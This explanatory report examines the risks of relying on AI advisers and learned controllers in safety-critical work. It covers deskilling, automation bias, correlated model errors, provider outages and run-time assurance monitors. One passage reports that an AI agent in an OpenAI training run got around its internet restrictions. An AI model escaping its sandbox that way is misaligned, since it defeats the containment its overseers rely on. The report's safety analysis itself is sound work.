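Some of the first evidence from everyday work with AI comes from colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps, including adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark possible polyps on the screen as the camera moves.

In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres began using it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

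Something other than AI or chance could also explain the decline. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. They adjusted for some differences and still found a decline, but could not adjust for everything that changed over those months.

A Norwegian trial followed individual doctors for longer and found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, had 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again. They analysed 5,013 examinations and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

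| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's rate after losing AI differed significantly from its rate before.

This result weakens the case for a large general loss of skill but does not rule out a smaller one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also had no group that never used AI, so improvement from ordinary experience could have hidden a loss.

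The two studies measured slightly different things in different situations. The Polish doctors worked without AI at centres that were still using it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up and may have returned to their old habits of searching. If that explains the difference, an unexpected AI failure would be more like the Polish case, but neither study tested this.

### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

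Manual backup has worked on a large scale when the task was simple and people had hours to complete it. On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The attackers also damaged the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so the companies could not close the breakers again from their control rooms.

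The companies sent crews to the substations, and the crews closed the breakers by hand. The companies restored power within about six hours, but ran parts of their networks without normal remote control for months.

The attack disabled the computers but left the breakers and their local controls intact. The operators knew what had gone wrong because they could see that breakers were open and customers had no power. If a crew took an extra hour, homes stayed cold for that much longer, whereas the pilots of Air France 447 had only minutes to identify a stall. The recovery is good evidence for keeping local controls and enough people to reach them, but it gives little reason to expect success when a fault is confusing or develops quickly.

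### What practice can preserve

Occasional practice often seems to be enough to maintain physical skills that people have learned thoroughly. Procedures and diagnosis need more frequent practice, and US rules for pilots reflect this. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but loses permission to fly on instruments after six months.

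Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. The vessel's owner could do this with the heater, because the protection system would still act at 100 °C. Where hand control would be too risky or expensive, operators need a simulator. A simple one can teach them how the process behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions.

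Diagnosis is harder to practise, because operators who rehearse the same five faults every year may learn to recognise only those five. In the experiment with Boeing 747 pilots, those who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggested that this training may cover only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and recommended teaching general strategies. For the vessel, a trainer could falsify a different instrument's reading in each drill, so that the operator learns to compare readings before acting.

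People could also follow the automation more actively, for example by predicting its next step. This requires few resources, but Casner and colleagues questioned whether people can keep it up when the system almost never fails.

None of these studies randomly assigned people to different amounts of practice and then tested them in an unexpected failure, so they do not show whether monthly drills are much better than yearly ones, or how much of their simulator training people can use in a real emergency. They also did not test reactor crews, who train in teams and follow detailed written procedures. A plant owner who wants to credit an operator's action still has to time the plant's own crews responding to unexpected faults, and repeat the test as their experience of manual control becomes less recent.

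## What happens when an AI adviser is missing or wrong

An AI adviser leaves the decision to a person, so its failure causes no sudden handover of control. But operators who are used to a screen that names the fault may be slower to diagnose one without it, and may follow the screen when it is wrong. Before relying on them in an emergency, the plant's owner needs to know whether they can perform the safety function in time, both when the adviser is unavailable and when it presents a wrong diagnosis as certain.

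### When the criterion's logic applies to an adviser

As long as the automatic protection works, the emergency cooling starts whatever the screen shows, so the heated vessel's owner can formally leave the adviser out of the single failure analysis.

That changes once the safety analysis relies on an action that the adviser influences. Suppose again that the three logic units lock up, and the operator has 40 minutes from the alarm to start a pump by hand in the pump house. The owner estimated that this would take 28 minutes, including 12 to work out what had failed and find the procedure. An adviser that identifies the fault in two minutes saves ten minutes, which the owner uses to justify a smaller crew. The manual action now depends on the adviser as much as on the pump's electricity supply.

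The same dependence can develop without any change to the analysis. Crews will use the adviser's screen if it is always on, and simulator trials with the screen on measure the crew and adviser together. Bad advice could then cause the crew to fail at an action that the owner justified years before buying the adviser.

A second pump does not protect against wrong advice, because the same misled operator decides whether to start either pump. An analyst could also overlook the problem by recording the idle pumps as an operator error, which the European utilities' specification leaves out. But if the operator left both pumps off because of the advice, it makes more sense to count the advice and the idle pumps as one failure.

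### How an adviser can fail

| Failure | What the vessel's operator sees | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| No output | A blank screen | The panel, a written procedure and recent practice |
| Late output | A screen still working on its answer | A rule for when to stop waiting |
| Visible nonsense | A forecast of 900 °C | Enough knowledge to ignore it |
| Plausible error | A confident recommendation that fits the readings | A diagnosis made without the adviser |
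| Bad sensor data | A screen and panel that agree on the wrong temperature | A reading from a separate sensor |

A blank screen is the easiest failure to notice. A frozen screen is worse because it may still show a reassuring forecast from ten minutes ago. In both cases, crew members have to work as they did before the adviser was installed, which is harder if their diagnostic skills have faded.

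When an adviser's output is late, the operator loses time that the estimate does not include. Suppose the operator confirms the alarm by minute 3, waits 14 minutes for a recommendation, then gives up and starts the diagnosis from scratch. The pump starts at minute 42, two minutes too late. Without an adviser, the same operator would have started the pump with 12 minutes to spare.

A plausible error is the hardest failure to detect because the screen looks the same as when the adviser is right. Suppose the adviser blames a weak circulating pump, recommends raising its speed, and forecasts that the temperature will level off at 108 °C. The liquid is warming by 0.4 °C a minute, so every reading fits the forecast for 20 minutes. The operator has no reason to doubt it until the temperature passes 108 °C. Diagnosis, the walk and the pump start take another 25 minutes, so cooling begins five minutes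 too late.

The operator could have caught the mistake earlier by diagnosing the fault independently, but that takes the 12 minutes the adviser was supposed to save. An operator who has seen 99 correct recommendations has little reason to spend 12 minutes checking the hundredth. A language model can also explain a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one. The adviser may also wrongly report "no action needed", which gives the operator no proposed action to question.

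Bad sensor data can mislead even an operator who checks the AI's advice. If the adviser and the panel both take their temperature reading from the frozen logic units, they are a single source. An operator who counts them as two may dismiss the separate thermometer's alarm as faulty.

### Better on average, but vulnerable to one fault

An adviser can reduce the total number of failures and still leave the crew unable to tolerate one fault in it. Suppose, with invented figures, that:

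- Crews without an adviser fail in 5% of emergencies.
- The adviser is wrong in 1% of emergencies, and crews accept its wrong advice 60% of the time.
- When the adviser is right, crews still fail in 1% of emergencies.

If crews who reject wrong advice always go on to act correctly, the chance of failure with the adviser is:

0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0159, or about 1.6%

That is less than a third of the unaided rate. The table splits 10,000 emergencies into those where the adviser is right and those where it is wrong. Its figures are based on the assumption that unaided crews would do equally well in both groups.

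| | Emergencies | Failures without the adviser | Failures with the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 9,900 | 495 | 99 |
| Adviser wrong | 100 | 5 | 60 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 159 |

The adviser prevents 396 failures in the top row and causes 55 in the middle row. In the 100 emergencies where it is wrong, the crew is 12 times as likely to fail as it would be with the screen off. The real difference may be smaller, because the emergencies an adviser gets wrong are probably harder for people too.

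An analyst applying the single failure criterion would assume that the adviser gives wrong advice, however rare that is, and in this example the function usually then fails. The average result supports installing the adviser, but it does not show that the crew can cope with a fault in it. The same conflict arises in choosing between one excellent pump and two mediocre ones.

An adviser can lower the average failure rate even if crews never catch its mistakes. If crews accepted every piece of wrong advice, they would fail in 199 of the 10,000 emergencies, still well below the 500 without the adviser. If they accepted 60% of it, the adviser would have to be wrong in almost 7% of emergencies before crews failed as often with it as without it. An owner therefore can't show that operators are an effective check on the adviser just by showing that accidents fell after it was introduced.

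The effect of an outage is also hard to see in an average. Suppose the adviser is unavailable in one emergency out of 100, and that crews, who now seldom work without it, fail in 20% of those emergencies. The overall failure rate rises only from 159 to about 177 per 10,000 emergencies, but during the outage crews fail four times as often as they did before the owner bought the adviser.

### How often people accept wrong advice

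The 60% acceptance rate would be the hardest figure for an owner to measure, because good advisers are seldom wrong. Researchers have measured such rates mostly in medicine, where they can show doctors wrong advice on purpose or collect an AI system's own mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two mistakes it can cause: acting on wrong advice, and missing a problem that the system did not flag.

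In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered each question alone, then saw a language model's answer and the medical sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported the model's answer and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 doctors improved. After seeing the model's answer, doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

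What doctors did when they disagreed with the model depended heavily on the sources:

| | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

It was reasonable for the doctors to use the sources as a check, because the model was right far more often when a source supported its answer. But this made the model's mistakes very persuasive when a source seemed to support them. The doctors gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong (35%), and in 15 of the 23 where a source seemed to support the mistake (65%). These numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged whether a source supported the model's answer, so the study does not prove that the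 citations caused the difference.

The vessel's operator might resist wrong advice less often than the doctors did. Chanda and colleagues had the doctors commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this order reduces over-reliance. An operator with an adviser on the screen, however, sees the recommendation as soon as the alarm sounds.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product while they rated 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong and 82.3% when it was right. Inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% and 79.7% correctly. The suggestions came from the researchers,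 not a working AI system, and were wrong much more often than a marketed product's should be.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%. AI advice turned a right judgement into a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. The 560 include all the cases in which the advice was right or the expert was already wrong, so this seemingly much lower rate is not the rate at which experts accepted wrong advice. The advice led experts to correct 29 mistakes, fewer than the 38 it caused. Time pressure did not make changes from right to wrong more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

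An acceptance rate of 60% is therefore plausible for some people in some conditions, but we can't infer the rate in control rooms from results in skin clinics. The rate also depends on how hard it is to disagree. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. A 2010 review, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that people skip their own checks most when they have many other demands on their attention. An operator with 50 alarms sounding and an eight-minute walk to the pump house faces both the extra effort and the competing demands.

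According to *Trusting the Tool*, an AI adviser's explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An operator at the vessel can check "thermometer 2 has read exactly 97.3 °C for an hour" at a glance, but may need a laboratory test to check "the reaction is slowing because the catalyst is depleted".

### Whether a person with AI beats the better of the two

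Owners often justify an AI adviser by saying that the person and the machine will catch each other's mistakes. If so, the two together should do better than either alone. Medical trials have generally found that doctors do better with a language model than without one, but not that they do better than the model alone.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. Goh and colleagues reported in 2024 that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In their 2025 trial of decisions about patient care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, some doctors saw the AI's opinion first and others used it as a second opinion. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors working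 with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

The figures from Chanda and colleagues fit this pattern. On the 192 questions that three doctors rated, the model was right about 87.5% of the time, a figure calculated from its results with and without a supporting source. Doctors who had seen its answers were right 82.6% of the time. The two percentages come from overlapping but not identical sets of questions. If the gap is real, the doctors overruled good advice more often than they corrected bad advice.

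*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a language model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not improve specialists' results. When the model's answers were biased, most of the benefit disappeared, and having the model reason further did not restore it.

These trials undermine the assumption that a person in the loop automatically counts as an independent check. The extra time in the 2025 trial is also a concern, since the vessel's operator has only 12 minutes to spare. But the results do not justify removing the operator and letting the adviser start the pumps, because the trials compare average accuracy on a set of cases. Without the operator, every mistake by the adviser would defeat the function, and nobody would be there when the adviser had no output.

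### Whether a second model is an independent check

The owner could instead buy a second adviser from another company and have the operator act only when the two agree. Suppose each is wrong in 100 emergencies out of 10,000. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in about one emergency. But suppose both are wrong in 40, and give the same wrong recommendation in 35 of those. Comparing their recommendations then exposes 65 of the first adviser's 100 mistakes. In the other 35, the second adviser makes the same mistake, which may make the operator more likely to accept it.

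Whether a second model helps therefore depends on how often both are wrong and how often they then agree. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines these into one measure. It is the share of comparisons in which both models give the same wrong answer, out of all those in which at least one is wrong. At least one of the vessel's two advisers is wrong in 160 emergencies, and both give the same wrong answer in 35 of these, so the measure is 22%. For independent advisers, it would be no more than about 0.5%.

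*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If a question has three wrong options, choosing among them at random would produce agreement a third of the time.

In the same test, a majority vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting was not a reliable way to find which one. Weak models in the vote probably explain part of the shortfall. But if 15 models were each right only 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right on about 98% of questions.

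Forecasting is closer to what the vessel's adviser does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. In other research, the correlation among human forecasters is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could foresee makes every good forecaster wrong in the same direction, but that cannot easily explain why the models' errors were so much more alike than people's.

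Buying advisers from different companies may help less than it appears to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models and found a pair, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that had no publicly stated connection but gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when they were wrong, even when they came from different developers. An owner who replaces both advisers with better ones may therefore get fewer mistakes in total, but comparing the advisers' answers may miss a larger share of them.

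These are general tests of language models and should not be used to estimate β for a chemical plant. But given these results and Knight and Leveson's experiment with student programmers, separate development alone is weak evidence of independence, so the owner would have to measure how often the two advisers fail together on realistic faults at the vessel. A second model can still expose mistakes that the two do not share. A plain thermometer with its own alarm is a more independent check, since it has no training data in common with either adviser.

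### When the provider is the shared cause

Many advisers run on a language model in a provider's data centre, which customers reach over the internet. A failure there affects every customer at once. If 50 vessels each had an adviser on a local computer, a burned-out chip would leave one crew without advice, whereas a fault at a shared provider can leave all 50 crews without it. A software update that introduces a plausible error could also mislead all 50.

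Short outages are a familiar problem. *Globalni izpad ChatGPT-ja*, a Slovenian news report, describes a worldwide ChatGPT outage of about two hours that also affected the interface other companies' software uses to reach OpenAI's models. Reporter.gr's *Παγκόσμιο κρασάρισμα για το ChatGPT*, a Greek report, describes a worldwide outage in which some requests returned an error and others timed out. An adviser built on the service would have failed visibly in the first case and kept its operator waiting in the second. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed a possible problem with one model across three parts of that interface. A partial failure like this can be harder for an operator to recognise than a dead connection.

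Two hours is three times as long as the vessel's operator has, and a provider can also withdraw a model for weeks, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The company released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government learned of a method for getting past Fable 5's safeguards and ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the company disabled both models for all customers.

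Most of those customers had nothing to do with the government's concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company could not check nationality in real time, so it had to cut off everybody. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave approval on 26 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension, but customers using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had no firm date.

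Anthropic's other models stayed available during the suspension of Fable 5, so an adviser that could switch to an older Claude model would have kept working. That adviser would still fail if Anthropic's whole service went down. A fallback at another provider would cover both cases, unless the plant's own internet connection failed.

The restored Fable 5 also behaved differently. Anthropic had added a stricter filter, which blocked harmless programming requests more often. After notifying the user, it passed blocked requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. A plant owner who had tested an adviser on Fable 5 in early June would have needed to retest it in July, including the cases in which Opus 4.8 answered instead.

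OpenAI stopped a training run after an AI agent in it got around its internet restrictions on 20 September 2026. The company then paused other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use includes searching the web or running code, so the wording could cover a customer's AI adviser.

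Later reports indicate that the pause was internal. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) states that training and internal inference resumed on 1 October after 11 days, and that the new controls apply to research environments separate from those customers use. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* also refers to internal use. Neither mentions customers losing access. The pause is therefore not an example of a provider cutting off its users, although it shows how quickly a company may stop running its own models after a safety incident.

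An outage may also coincide with the emergency, because a regional power failure or a cyberattack could disturb the vessel and cut its internet connection at the same time. When analysing accidents, the owner of a plant with a remote adviser could therefore assume that the internet connection is lost wherever this would make the accident worse, as the European utilities' specification does with outside power.

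## Designs that keep working when the AI is switched off

An internet failure or a wrong forecast can coincide with an emergency, so the rest of the plant has to be able to handle one without the AI. When an AI sends commands directly to equipment, engineers can add a device that checks each command and switches to a simpler controller if the check fails. An AI adviser sends its output to a person, so there is no command to check and the owner needs other safeguards.

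### A simple controller behind a complex one

Run-time assurance is a design in which a simple, trusted monitor overrules a complex controller when the controller's commands would be unsafe. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explained that nobody has to know whether a command is correct, as long as it leaves the process in a state that a simple controller can stabilise. In his example, the Boeing 777, a sophisticated flight control program should keep the aircraft within the conditions that a simpler program can handle. The simpler program uses 747 control laws that have more than 25 years of service.

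Sha also argued that simplicity makes programs reliable with less effort. Foo summarises Sha's model in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The model takes a program's reliability to be e^(−*C*/*E*), where *C* is its complexity and *E* is the effort spent on it. With *C* = 1 and *E* = 10, a single program is about 90% reliable. Three voting versions, each with a third of the effort, reach only 83% even if they fail independently. A program a tenth as complex reaches 98% with half the effort. The formula is an assumption, and the three versions beat the single program if both designs get a little over twice the effort.

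Suppose the heated vessel's owner replaces the control system with a learned controller, a neural network that uses less electricity, and keeps the old controller as the backup. Every 30 seconds:

1. The learned controller proposes settings for the heater and circulating pump.
2. The monitor reads the temperature and predicts the state of the vessel at the next check if the equipment follows the command.
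3. If that state is in the recoverable region, the monitor passes the command.
4. If not, the old controller takes over, turns the heater off and runs the circulating pump at full speed.

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup can keep the process within its limits from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. A car that is *d* metres from the wall and can brake at *a* metres per second squared can stop in time only if its speed *v*, in metres per second, satisfies *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. With *a* = 8, two feet is enough to stop from about 7 miles an hour.

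The switching condition can be written with *x* for the current state, *u* for the proposed command, *F*(*x*, *u*) for the predicted next state and *R* for the recoverable region:

- If *F*(*x*, *u*) is in *R*, send *u*.
- Otherwise, send the backup's command.

A process that starts in *R* then stays there, because the monitor passes only commands that will end with the process in *R*, and the backup never takes it out. This argument does not depend on how the complex controller works, so the owner can retrain the neural network without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues still warn that run-time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the complex controller.

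### Where to put the switching line

The owner wants to keep the liquid below 100 °C so that the learned controller never sets off the separate protection system. If the liquid heats by at most 2 °C a minute and the backup's cooling takes five minutes to take effect, the liquid can gain 10 °C in that time. Control therefore has to switch to the backup at 90 °C or below.

The monitor sees only a reading. If the thermometer can read 1.5 °C too low, the liquid may already be at 90 °C when the display shows 88.5 °C. Between checks, the liquid can gain another 1 °C. The highest reading at which the monitor can leave the learned controller in charge, whatever it commands, is therefore:

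limit − rate × (delay + checking interval) − sensor error = 100 − 2 × (5 + 0.5) − 1.5 = 87.5 °C

That is 7.5 °C above the normal operating temperature. If the backup needed nine minutes, the line would fall to 79.5 °C and the old controller would take over during normal operation. The owner would then have to buy faster cooling or run the vessel at a lower temperature.

A monitor that takes the command into account can be less strict. At a reading of 88 °C, the liquid may actually be at 89.5 °C. A command that could heat it by 2 °C a minute might bring it to 90.5 °C by the next check, so the monitor blocks it. A command that heats it by no more than 0.5 °C a minute would bring it to 89.75 °C at most, so the monitor can allow it.

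Engineers can calculate the recoverable region in advance or have the monitor simulate the backup's response at every check. A region calculated in advance needs little computing during operation, but for a complicated process it is often much smaller than it could be. A simulation can allow the process to operate in more states, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go. Engineers seldom have a precise model of a chemical process, and Foo notes that they may have to find the region by experiment. At the vessel, they could switch to the backup at gradually higher temperatures, starting well below the limit, and record how much the liquid warms after each switch.

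### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has applied this idea in F-16 fighters since 2014, with the human pilot as the complex controller. The system predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now. When that path comes too close to the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. According to Hobbs and colleagues, Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the instructor's third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

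The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a web page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. These counts are good evidence that the principle works outside the laboratory, but calculating a failure rate would also require counts of missed dives and needless pull-ups.

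The designers put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. One pilot warned during development that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The designers therefore wanted it to act very late. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they became uncomfortable, and the designers used the results to set a target of acting less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

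Auto GCAS must also stay inactive if equipment it depends on has failed, which leaves the pilot in control. This default is sensible when the pilot is usually competent. The vessel should have the opposite default, with the old controller taking over from the learned one if the monitor fails.

### When the model is wrong

The proof that a process stays in its recoverable region applies to a mathematical model, and the real process may behave differently. If the vessel's liquid can heat by 3 °C a minute instead of 2 °C, it may be at 89 °C when the monitor reads 87.5 °C, at 90.5 °C by the next check, and at 105.5 °C before the backup's cooling takes effect. The protection system would intervene at 100 °C, which is a good reason to keep it separate.

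Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, measured this effect on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The monitor checked commands every 0.05 seconds. In simulations that used the same equations as the safety proof, looking one check ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres in 4,000 runs. On the real robot, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering at random moments and got very different results:

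| How far ahead the monitor looked | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.68 m |

The longer look-ahead provided a safety margin for effects the equations left out. The researchers chose its length by trial and error, so the working robot no longer had the formal guarantee that made the design attractive.

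They then trained a neural network on recordings of a person steering the robot and let the network drive. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path in three runs. A backup controller took over about once per run, for about a second at most. These figures exclude takeovers at the start and end that the researchers attributed to breaks in the path. The experiment did test run-time assurance around a learned controller, but three runs show little about rare errors.

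Evidence from aircraft with learned controllers is thinner. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that a safety filter on a modified F-16 passed all 14 test points in September 2024, even when the pilot deliberately flew at the limits. However, those tests used a human pilot, not a learned controller. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network controlled a model of the same aircraft, but only in simulation.

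Damage can also make a good model wrong. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) proposed a second monitor that estimates how far the process has departed from its model and switches to a more robust backup when the difference is too large. The proof assumes that no sensors or actuators fail, so it does not cover a stuck thermometer or a jammed valve.

### Shared sensors, dead backups and repeated switching

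Like the protection system, the monitor needs its own thermometer, separate from the controller's, and a way to detect when that thermometer fails. Auto GCAS uses hardware and software checks to guard against single failures. Checking that each reading is in a plausible range would miss a thermometer stuck at 75 °C, but comparing two thermometers would reveal the fault once the liquid warmed.

The backup may also stop working without anyone noticing. If the circulating pump has clogged and its cooling now takes eight minutes to work, the liquid will reach 106 °C after a switch at 90 °C. A failed monitor or switch can also prevent the takeover. The owner therefore has to test the whole takeover regularly, including the monitor, switch and pump, and measure how long the cooling takes to work.

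Even when every part works, control can pass back and forth between the old and learned controllers every few minutes, which wears out equipment and confuses the operator. This happens when the old controller cools the liquid to 87 °C and the learned controller takes over and heats it past 87.5 °C, so the old controller has to step in again. The owner can require the liquid to cool to 83 °C before the learned controller returns, or leave the old controller in charge until a person has found the cause. Some filters avoid abrupt switches by adjusting each command only as much as safety requires, though this takes more computing.

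An automatic override can itself be dangerous, as MCAS was on the 737 MAX. Auto GCAS therefore lets the pilot interrupt a recovery, and the vessel's operator needs a similar way to stop the backup.

### Safeguards for an adviser

An adviser issues no commands, but a monitor can check the commands of the person who follows its advice. Sha gives the example of a patient after surgery who presses a button for more painkiller, which could be lethal in excess. The pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. A similar monitor at the vessel could block a command to turn up the heater at 88 °C, even if the adviser had recommended it. It could not help if the adviser persuaded the operator to do nothing, because there would be no command to block.

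A one-way data link prevents the adviser, or an attacker who has broken into it, from sending commands to the plant. One common type is an optical fibre with a light source at the plant's end and only a receiver at the adviser's end, so readings can leave the plant but nothing can come back along the fibre. The owner can verify this by inspecting how the link is built. The link doesn't improve the advice, which needs its own screen, separate from the plant's network.

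A one-way link mostly causes inconvenience. The receiver can't report that a reading went missing, so the sender has to number its messages and repeat them. The operator has to enter recommended settings by hand, which takes time and allows typing errors. The Ukrainian electricity companies could not have used a one-way link for their substations, because they needed to send commands there. An adviser only needs to receive data, so the link limits it much less.

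Operators also need raw measurements on permanent display, from sensors and wiring that don't depend on the adviser. The misleading valve lamp at Three Mile Island illustrates the danger of going without them. But a display doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. In the simulator study, several Boeing 747 pilots noticed signs of a faulty heading indicator but didn't identify the fault. The owner also has to pay for extra sensors, calibration and panel space, and too many readings can make the important ones hard to find.

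As another safeguard, the crew can record their own diagnosis before the screen shows the adviser's. This may reduce over-reliance, but the dermatology doctors who answered first still changed some right answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's.

At the vessel, the crew would spend 12 minutes on their own diagnosis and perhaps two more comparing it with the adviser's, so the emergency pump would start at minute 30 instead of minute 28. The owner could no longer use the adviser to justify a smaller crew. But the records would show how often crews are right on their own and how often they abandon a correct diagnosis, which are both hard to measure any other way. The owner would also need a rule for disagreements. Since needless cooling does little harm, the rule could be to start the pump whenever either diagnosis requires it.

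Finally, crews can work some shifts with the adviser off to maintain their skills, much as Bainbridge suggested that operators regularly take manual control. The evidence for adviser-off shifts is weak because neither colonoscopy study tested scheduled practice.

The cost depends on how often the adviser is off. The table reuses the failure rates from the earlier invented example and assumes that scheduled practice lowers the rate during outages from 20% to the original unaided 5%:

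| Shifts with the adviser off | Failures per 10,000 emergencies |
|---|---|
| None | 177 |
| 1 in 50 | 169 |
| 1 in 10 | 196 |

With these figures, a little practice without the AI helps, but too much does more harm than good. More practice would be worthwhile if outages tended to coincide with emergencies. Operators can avoid this harm by practising in a simulator, or by covering the AI's screen during ordinary work and uncovering it when a real alarm sounds.

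### A ladder of degraded modes

Operators need to know in advance what they may do when part of the automation is missing. A ladder of degraded modes sets this out, with a trigger for each step so that nobody has to negotiate it during a fault. This one, with invented figures, covers the vessel with both a learned controller and an adviser:

| Mode | Trigger | People needed | Permitted operation |
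|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Every system passes its checks | Two operators | Full heat |
| Adviser off | No new output for two minutes, a wrong answer to a test case, or a scheduled shift | Two operators who have recently practised without it | Full heat |
| Old controller in charge | The monitor fails, or overrules the learned controller twice in a shift | Two operators, and an engineer to find the cause | Reduced heat |
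| Manual control | The old controller fails, or differs from the panel by more than 3 °C | Two operators, one always at the panel | Reduced heat, no new batch, shutdown after eight hours |
| Shutdown | During manual control, an emergency train is lost or only one operator remains; in any mode, no independent temperature reading | One operator, with relief on the way | Heater off, pumps running until the liquid is cold |

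The triggers use clocks, thermometers and test cases with known answers, so they do not depend on the adviser's estimate of its confidence. None of them detects a plausible wrong diagnosis during a real fault. Full automation therefore needs as many people as operation without the adviser. An outage also comes without warning, so a second operator who is at home may arrive too late.

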